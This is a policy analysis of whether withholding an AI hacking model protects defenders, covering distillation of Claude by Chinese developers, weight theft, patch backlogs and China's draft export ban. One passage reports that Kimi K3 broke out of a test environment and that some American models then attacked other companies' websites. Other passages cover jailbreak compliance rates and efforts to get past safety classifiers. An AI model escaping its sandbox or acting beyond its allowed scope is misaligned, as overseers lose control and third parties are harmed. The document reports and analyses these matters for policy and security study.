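*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write practice problems and solutions. It can reveal the reasoning steps between question and answer, which many American developers hide to prevent this. It can also clean up training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts so that the weaker model learns which ones worked.

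#### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It claimed that they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

The reported numbers then rose quickly. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to a letter described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). By September it had raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million between May and July, over nine times the February figure for all three companies. Part of the increase may reflect better detection. *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude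 en secreto* (Infobae, 2026) lists seven Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused by then.

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government to punish them. But OpenAI has also named Chinese companies, and Google has described similar activity without naming anyone. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who studies competition between the United States and China, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of the practice. The White House issued a memo about it the same month. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Some Chinese engineers have acknowledged it too. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that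 Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

#### How much ability it transfers

It is much harder to say how much the copying helps. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without, but CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do best on subjects such as programming, which may be because those skills are easy to copy or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers will pay for.

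CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep copying outputs if it didn't pay. That is reasonable, but copying can pay by saving money on data without doing much to close the gap.

Open models show more clearly what distillation can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a test of competition mathematics. R1 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though it uses only about 37 billion for each token. A model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total, scored 72.6% after researchers trained it on R1's outputs. One with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI warns that distilled models often do worse outside the subjects they trained on.

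About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Nathan Lambert estimated that the exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Chinese companies therefore had plenty of material, though much of it may have been of little use.

Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures are consistent if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months of progress. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in compute at 16 to 1, which is four doublings, and a fourfold increase makes up two of them.

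The estimate also fits the measured lag. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours calculated that China's shortage of compute alone should put it about 13 months behind, but its models are only about six and a half months behind. Talented researchers and borrowed methods could explain some of that difference, and Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Copying therefore seems to save Chinese developers some months, with six near the top of the range.

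#### Whether hacking ability transfers

Z.ai is the most useful case for release decisions. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's September report, Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable 5. It gave up because the model's defences were hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. It also collected reasoning from Opus 4.8 to use in its GLM models. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges in June and July to the company.

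Yet both older Claude models that Z.ai allegedly copied were much worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 roughly matched. GLM-5.3 must therefore have learned some of its skill in another way, unless Z.ai also had access to a stronger model without Anthropic detecting it.

Z.ai most likely combined copying with its own reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. This method suits exploits because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit worked. The model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn this way, and copied examples help it do so. It can then improve beyond those examples. If this is right, even an older public model can help a rival start developing a skill that other developers are withholding in their newest models.

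This case gives some support to both safeguards and delay. Z.ai apparently could not copy Fable 5's hacking ability, even though the model was on general release, because classifiers protected it. That account comes from the company that built the classifiers. Z.ai still reached Mythos Preview's level by August, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have done so if Anthropic had started selling that model in April.

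#### What a delay prevents

Delaying a model's release directly delays copying, because rivals cannot copy the answers of a model they cannot query. Copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

Restricted release should protect a model from distillation almost as well as complete secrecy. Distillation needs a great many requests, and Alibaba's peaked at almost three million a day. That much traffic can go unnoticed among millions of ordinary customers, but it would stand out among the two hundred or so organisations in Project Glasswing. A group that gets into a partner's account can still use the model to attack somebody, but it would struggle to collect enough answers to train a competitor.

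The protection is only as good as the least careful American developer's. A Chinese company that can't query Claude can query another American model with similar skills, and other Chinese companies can then learn from the result. From late April, for example, GPT-5.5 was an alternative to Mythos Preview.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once and can remove its safeguards. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than training it required.

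Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for RAND, defined five levels of security for model weights. Each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who take whatever opportunities they find.
- Level 3: organised criminal groups and disloyal employees.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
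- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not independently confirm the rating, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar assessment on the record. She is quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying they were "not even fully" at level 3, which she considers well below what it takes to stop China.

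Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against nation-state hackers using advanced methods or against sophisticated insiders. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. This is better evidence than the unnamed sources, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness.

The companies have had break-ins, but none of those reported involved stolen weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model. The group could use the model but did not have a copy of it. The public evidence therefore shows that a capable state could probably steal a frontier model,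 but not that any state has done so.

Level 5 protection could take five years of research and a huge investment, according to a talk summarised in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Rosen says companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow their research. She also thinks they need classified intelligence and expert help from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require the companies to do more.

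Pausing training protects against theft better than postponing a release does, because the developer can improve its security before there is a new model to steal. Anthropic gave this as one reason for its six-week delay. Six weeks is short compared with five years, but a developer can fix some weaknesses much sooner than it can reach level 5.

Postponing general release affects the risk of theft in two opposing ways, both probably small. A model sold to millions of customers has to run in many data centres, often including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so withholding it gives thieves fewer places to steal it from. But a model that nobody can buy is more tempting to steal. One criminal has already attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model. If a developer guards a dangerous model poorly, withholding it from customers will not necessarily delay China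 in getting it.

#### The leak of 2017

The National Security Agency has much better protection than an AI company, and it still lost control of its hacking tools. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that experts traced to the agency. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for years without telling Microsoft.

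Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the leak, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did billions of dollars of damage, much of it to companies far from its original target in Ukraine. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

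Both countries thus used an American tool that its owner had never meant to release. Withholding it kept it from them only until the secret got out. Anthropic, by contrast, reports the flaws that Mythos Preview finds so that maintainers can fix them. But a stolen model may be more dangerous than EternalBlue was, because a model can keep finding new flaws. EternalBlue exploited only one, and it became less useful as more computers installed the patch.

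The table compares the four channels.

| Channel | Strength of the evidence | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent progress | Strong that Chinese developers innovate, weak on how many months this saves them | Very little, since an announcement already shows rivals what is possible |
| Chips | Strong that China relies on American chips and rents them abroad, while the largest smuggling case is still only a charge | None on the supply of chips, though a delay protects people for longer when rivals have fewer |
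| Copied outputs | Strong that it happens, moderate that it saves several months, weak on hacking ability in particular | Prevents copying of the withheld model, but not of similar models on sale |
| Stolen weights | Strong that developers couldn't stop a determined state, with no reported theft of frontier weights | Doesn't prevent theft, and may make the model a more attractive target |

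## What defenders gain from the months a delay buys

Delaying the release of a hacking model gives defenders a few months to repair software before criminals and rivals can use the model to attack whatever remains unrepaired. Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and put Fable 5 on general sale 63 days later, on 9 June. Defenders had longer than that, because Fable 5 blocks most hacking requests. Around 28 August, about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

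To use that time, somebody has to find a flaw, check that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, so the later steps now take most of the time.

### From discovery to patch

When Anthropic announced on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, it did not say how many they had repaired. It has published more about a parallel search of open-source software, which it runs with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws the models find, judge how serious each is, and write reports for the maintainers.

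This checking is slow, and the backlog is growing. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 94% to be real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for 8 October as more than 29,000 possible flaws, about 6,000 of them reviewed. In less than four weeks, the models found almost 9,000 more possible flaws, while people reviewed a few hundred.

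Anthropic has tried to get around the bottleneck by sending unchecked findings to maintainers who agree to take them. Maintainers had received 3,225 by November. This gets reports out sooner, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check them.

The table shows how many reported flaws had patches by each date. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, made the independent counts from Anthropic's ledger of its findings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published the June figures.

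| Count | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May, serious flaws only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, published 7 June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Garrity, September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Garrity, November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The two November counts match on how many flaws maintainers had been told about, but not on how many they had fixed. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details secret until its disclosure period ends. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted a similar mismatch in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. He sells security data and has criticised Glasswing from the start, but anyone can repeat his count.

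The early reports are a fairer measure of how fast maintainers work than either November percentage, because Anthropic added 63% of the ledger's entries after Garrity's September count. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by the beginning of June, and five months later Anthropic counted 629 patches. Even if every patch had gone to an early report, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. That maximum would be higher if many early reports were duplicates, but some patches must have gone to later reports, which lowers the share of early reports fixed.

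Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, so it understates the usual wait. Several maintainers told the company they had too little time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The software industry has never expected quick repairs. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Maintainers who learned of a flaw on 7 April could therefore have taken until 6 July to repair it within the convention. By then Fable 5 had been out for almost four weeks, apart from its suspension in June.

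The number of serious flaws is also uncertain. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than Anthropic's totals suggest, though people still have to read every report to find the serious ones. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims.

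### Firefox and curl

A well-prepared team can fix many security bugs in a short time, as Firefox's did. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes for April 2026. The browser's developers had made 20 to 30 a month in 2025, or 240 to 360 over the year, so Anthropic was right that they made more in that one month than in all of 2025.

Mythos Preview found 271 of these bugs, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 150. It also found about a third of another 111, bringing its share to roughly 73% of April's total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker usually needs several such bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox runs web pages in a *sandbox*, a process with few privileges. Mozilla normally fixes bugs without checking whether anyone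 could exploit them.

This result also depended on a system Mozilla had already built around Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. The system searched for bugs, removed duplicates and tracked each bug until a fix shipped. Mozilla began this work after repairing a first batch of bugs that Anthropic had sent in February. Firefox's security fixes from all sources had already risen to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March. When Mythos Preview arrived, engineers only had to swap the models. More than 100 people then contributed code to the repairs, a number few open-source projects could match.

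Mozilla also believes that this work can have a lasting effect. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If Holley is right, a few months of early access can permanently reduce the number of bugs left for later models to find. But Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Firefox 160 contained fixes for almost 100 catalogued flaws in November, so bugs remained after seven months, and programmers keep adding new code, which may contain more.

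Volunteers and a small staff maintain curl, a data-transfer tool that runs inside a huge number of other products. In the spring Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, and the maintainers confirmed one. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a later community search that found 18 more, including one that was 25 years old. None of the 18 was rated above medium.

Curl joined Anthropic's new scanning service in October, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report was so wrong that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but too long, and thinks they label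 bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he published his account.

Other projects may get more from the service than curl did, because curl is unusually well tested and its maintainers have recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But Stenberg's experience weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview in particular. He thinks other people with capable models would probably have found the same 45 problems. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, far more than the handful that came from Anthropic's two batches.

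### From patch to installation

Firefox mostly updates itself, but a company with thousands of servers usually tests each update first, because an update can break them. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a Microsoft security update in April that failed to install on many servers and could cause repeated restarts on others that controlled who could log in to a company's network. Microsoft issued repairs on 19 April.

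Administrators now have far more updates to test. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 at once, and in November nearly 1,100. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI for the volume. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. NIST, the American standards agency, can no longer analyse every newly catalogued flaw and prioritises those that attackers already use or that affect critical or government software.

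Attackers use only a small fraction of known software flaws. Researchers catalogued about 95,000 flaws in roughly the first ten months of 2026, and only around 200 of those were on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Administrators can therefore start with the flaws on that list. The list helps less against new attacks, because CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

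Some suppliers are trying to speed up installation. Microsoft has quietly extended free updates for Windows 10, which many people still use, until October 2027. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers who accept get protection sooner but run a greater risk of a faulty update like Microsoft's.

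### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers were getting faster before Mythos Preview existed. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, put the average time from patch to exploitation at 32 days for flaws exploited in 2021 and 2022, and at five days for 2023. VulnCheck found that about a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published. Both companies' figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited.

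A skilled attacker can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the repair and working out what was wrong with the lines that changed. Open-source maintainers make this easier because they publish the changed code, sometimes before users can get the finished update. Epoch AI's Firefox test with GLM-5.3 showed that a downloadable model can now do this analysis.

Criminals or spies have begun to turn new patches into working attacks automatically. Google and Mandiant announced in November that at least one operation no longer needed a person for this step, according to Help Net Security.

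Releasing a patch starts a race between attackers who study it and users who install it. Some versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, had a flaw that let in anyone who typed a long enough password. Within about a week of the flaw becoming public, several groups of attackers were using it, including some with botnets (networks of hijacked computers). CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, but few private companies work to such a short deadline.

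News of a flaw sometimes gets out before the patch. In November the research firm Calif found a flaw in Java, which runs a large share of the world's business software. Word of it leaked, so Calif went public early and the maintainers had to rush out a fix the same day, according to Hackaday. Administrators then had to replace Java everywhere it was running, including inside packaged applications where their scanning tools might not detect it.

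Other attackers don't need to study a patch to find a flaw. A group that Google suspects of having links to China exploited a zero-day in vCenter, VMware's software for managing servers, for more than two months before VMware released a fix.

Delaying general release can leave attackers with fewer zero-days and make them take longer to turn patches into attacks. But when defenders use the delay to search for flaws, they also produce many patches for attackers to study. Organisations that install these patches promptly become safer, while those that install them months late may be worse off than if nobody had looked, because each patch reveals a flaw they still have.

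### Whether anyone else would have found the flaw

Repairing a secret flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker knows about the flaw or would have found it. Two American studies from 2017 reached different conclusions about how often this happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a collection like this. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that 15 to 20% of such flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days.

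The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different kinds of flaw. The RAND collection came from specialists who built working exploits and had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often for a reward. Many of these people were searching the same popular programs with similar tools, so they were likely to find the same flaws.

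The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart compared one secret collection with the public record, so they could not see whether another government or gang was secretly holding the same flaw. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports, which show how often honest researchers find the same flaw but not how often an attacker has found it too. Both methods miss a flaw that two attackers have found and neither has disclosed.

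At RAND's rate, outsiders would find about 10 of every 1,000 secret flaws during a 63-day delay, compared with about 139 in 60 days at the Android rate. If RAND's figure is nearer the truth, outsiders would not soon have found most of the flaws that Glasswing repaired during the delay, and the benefit of those repairs comes later, when attackers get a similar model.

AI probably makes such overlaps more common. Suppose a program contains 10,000 flaws and two searchers each find 100 at random. On average, they will have only one flaw in common. If their tools let each of them find 5,000, about half of each searcher's flaws will also be found by the other. Real searches are not random, and two people who give the same model similar instructions should overlap even more, because they will notice and miss the same kinds of mistake.

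Early evidence supports the same conclusion. The maintainers of OpenSSH have seen "a number of cases" in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the term so that nearly all of these are cases in which its models found the same bug twice. They show that similar models find the same flaws, but not that outsiders do. Nobody has yet repeated either 2017 study with AI search.

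The more the flaws that defenders and attackers find overlap, the more useful a head start is, because defenders who have the model first can repair flaws that attackers would later find with it. Overlap also makes a backlog more dangerous, because somebody else may find a confirmed flaw during the months it waits for a report or a patch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted in June that ten of Anthropic's undisclosed findings had already passed the company's own 90-day limit and that 168 more soon would.

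### Systems that take years to repair

Some systems cannot be ready in 63 days or even 143. A controller in a factory or power station may run for decades, and its operator may have to stop production to update it. Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years, and the people responsible for them often forget them. Even office equipment can be too old to repair. In November the security company SonicWall told customers who still had one generation of its firewalls to replace them immediately.

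Encryption is an even slower case. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. Future quantum computers could solve some of them, so governments want everyone to adopt *post-quantum* methods, which rely on different problems. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the American post-quantum standards. The attack would itself require a quantum computer. Specialists judged that it falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

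The National Security Agency (NSA) issued two documents on 2 December that differ in tone. Its own advisory called AI discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" and told the owners of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. Its joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The two are compatible, because even a distant threat requires prompt action if replacing the encryption takes long enough. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) also reports that the agencies expect criminals and American adversaries to get these AI capabilities eventually.

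American agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to new encryption methods, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Some equipment checks its basic software with a method fixed in the hardware, and the owner may be unable to change that method after purchase. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them years later, so new encryption won't protect anything they have already copied. Holding back a model for two months makes hardly any difference to a schedule of about nine years.

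Owners of systems that can't be repaired quickly can still use a few months to protect them. The NSA advises them to isolate and monitor whatever they cannot repair immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A power company, for example, can disconnect an old controller from the internet long before it can install a new one. Such steps require staff and money but not a frontier model, so the company gains from the delay even without access to the delayed model.

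### Who gets the benefit

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, publicly warned organisations that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). The agencies said that entire organisations, and society as a whole, needed to respond. GLM-5.3 arrived about two months later, so the warning was timely but left little time to act.

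AISI describes the months before an open-weight model catches up with the best closed models as "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the closed ones. In July it put the gap at four to seven months and called this window short. If checking a single flaw takes two weeks, writing the patch another two and installing it two months, users are protected from that flaw after about three months, within the window. Tens of thousands of flaws cannot all be fixed in that time, because the same few reviewers and maintainers have to handle them.

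Only defenders with access to the model can also benefit from AISI's window. Just over fifty organisations could use Mythos Preview for most of the 63 days, and Anthropic added about 150 more only in the last week. Differential access, the proposal to give defenders access first, would have to include many more of them much sooner to make full use of a window this short.

The people who gained most were customers of organisations that had the model, enough engineers and a quick way to deliver updates. Firefox's users got hundreds of fixes without applying to Anthropic or knowing that Glasswing existed, and the same is true of anyone who uses Microsoft's or Apple's products and lets them update. The delay therefore protected a large group of people, not only a few large firms.

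Volunteers who maintain open-source software received thousands of reports of flaws but little help fixing them. Anthropic gave open-source groups $4 million, while it offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. A hospital or water company with old equipment and no security staff benefited from its suppliers' fixes only if it installed the updates, and it became easier to attack wherever it didn't.

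Wide access to a weaker model may have fixed more flaws than restricted access to a stronger one. In May, Anthropic said that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches on Anthropic's dashboard after seven months. Anthropic explains that the companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. The flaws they fixed may also have been easier to find and less serious, and Glasswing's partners made many repairs that no public total includes. But the comparison suggests that engineers with the authority and time to change the code were scarcer than models that could find its flaws.

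## Whether rivals hold back too

The race argument assumes that Chinese developers will release whatever they can build, however careful American ones are. Most of the evidence supported this assumption until the autumn of 2026, when several Chinese developers began to hold back. Ding and Anderson report that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI came with weaker offensive abilities, after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI that can attack critical systems.

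### Evidence that China will not hold back

In September 2025 CAISI published a test of how readily DeepSeek's models help with openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak is used. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The test measured willingness to help, not hacking skill. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer Chinese models, but Kimi K3's safeguards were still failing to stop attacks in July 2026. Ding and Anderson add that Kimi K3 broke out of AISI's test environment but, unlike some American models, did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

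DeepSeek also published R1-0528's weights, so better refusals would have delayed a determined attacker only briefly. That decision is therefore stronger evidence than the 94% figure that DeepSeek did not hold back.

Chinese companies have published few safety tests. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failing grades in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, partly for this reason. The institute cautioned that its index rewards self-regulation and openness, which are less common in China, where the state already regulates AI. A company that publishes no tests may still have run some, but foreigners have no way to judge how careful it was.

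A Chinese rule about software flaws also worries American officials. Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China have had to report each newly discovered vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually before a patch exists. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, and that the rule was a likely reason.

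The Chinese state gains more from this rule as AI finds more flaws. If Chinese software makers search their own products with a capable model, the state learns of every flaw they find while it is still unpatched. American agencies have also kept flaws secret, as the National Security Agency did with the one EternalBlue exploited, but American law doesn't require companies to report each new flaw to the government.

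This is good evidence that Chinese companies have had loose safeguards and that the Chinese state wants to know about flaws first. It doesn't show that Beijing would let anyone download a model that threatened Chinese networks.

### What Chinese developers have changed

Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber ability would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Alibaba reduced the offensive abilities of its latest flagship Qwen model and did not release the full version's weights.

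Alibaba's decision to stop publishing weights matters most, because nobody can undo it by altering a downloaded copy. It may also have been commercial. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have given up revenue by publishing their weights. Alibaba therefore had a reason to stop whether or not it was worried about hackers.

In August, before the government's proposal, Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. It held back the weights for two weeks, then published them for anyone to download. Most organisations need longer than that just to install a patch, and a maintainer has to write it first.

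Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of the reductions in Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. A tester could start by giving Kimi K3.1 Pro the tasks Kimi K3 has already attempted, such as The Last Ones. A score much lower than Kimi K3's would suggest that Moonshot had removed something.

A low score would not show how the developer achieved it. If the model merely refuses to hack, somebody with the weights can train it to comply. The ability is harder to restore if the developer left material about attacks out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends leaving out such material as a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says that no method removes the risk completely. Hacking also draws on general skill at programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep. A proper check would therefore include trying to retrain the model to hack, to measure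 how much work that takes.

Even then, the test would cover only the version on sale. Moonshot or Tencent could keep a full-strength copy for its own staff or give one to the government, as Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to selected partners while the public gets Fable 5.

### The draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of forty more technologies, 23 of them in AI, or requiring a licence for them. Comments closed on 15 November. The proposed bans and licences were still a draft in mid-November, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, but a requirement that companies register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting anything on the proposed list took effect immediately.

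Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the AI entries. Three of them bear on models that can hack:

- A ban on exporting AI technology that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
- A licence requirement for AI that helps to find vulnerabilities, above certain benchmarks.
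- A licence requirement for the weights, source code and architecture of very large or leading models. It applies to a model if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The size limits would miss some of the models that matter most here. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, and none of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, is therefore below both limits. The draft could cover a model like it only through the top-ten test or the entries on hacking.

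The exemptions matter even more. The controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain, for example because it was published as open source. Companies that want to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence, and the ministry says in published answers, reprinted by ITHome, that they could usually export as soon as they file. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet wouldn't need a licence.

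A foreign criminal could therefore still rent a restricted Chinese model, and apparently still download one whose developer had an automatic licence. Only the outright ban on attack technology would clearly stop a developer from exporting its model, and it is uncertain whether officials would apply the ban to a general-purpose model that can also hack. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to consider what a technology was designed for and what it can do, as well as its technical scores. A company could argue that it designed its model for programming.

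In the short term, the draft rule may even encourage releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before it becomes final, because anything already public will be exempt. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to identify open-source releases. Officials could use the answers to write a stricter final rule.

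Qian warns that Americans often mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements. The same caution applies to a draft ban, which so far shows only that the ministries want power over these exports.

### Safety or strategic advantage

China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and stop misuse. Its spokesperson mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors or malicious entities", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The concern is believable because China has plenty of infrastructure that criminals could attack.

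Other observers think Beijing mainly wants to protect an advantage. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hackers in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats these capabilities as "strategic assets". A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 welcomes the list, arguing that China now has technologies others want and can use them as bargaining tools, as the United States does with chips. The same proposal also covers solar panels, and their inclusion is hard to explain as a precaution against hackers.

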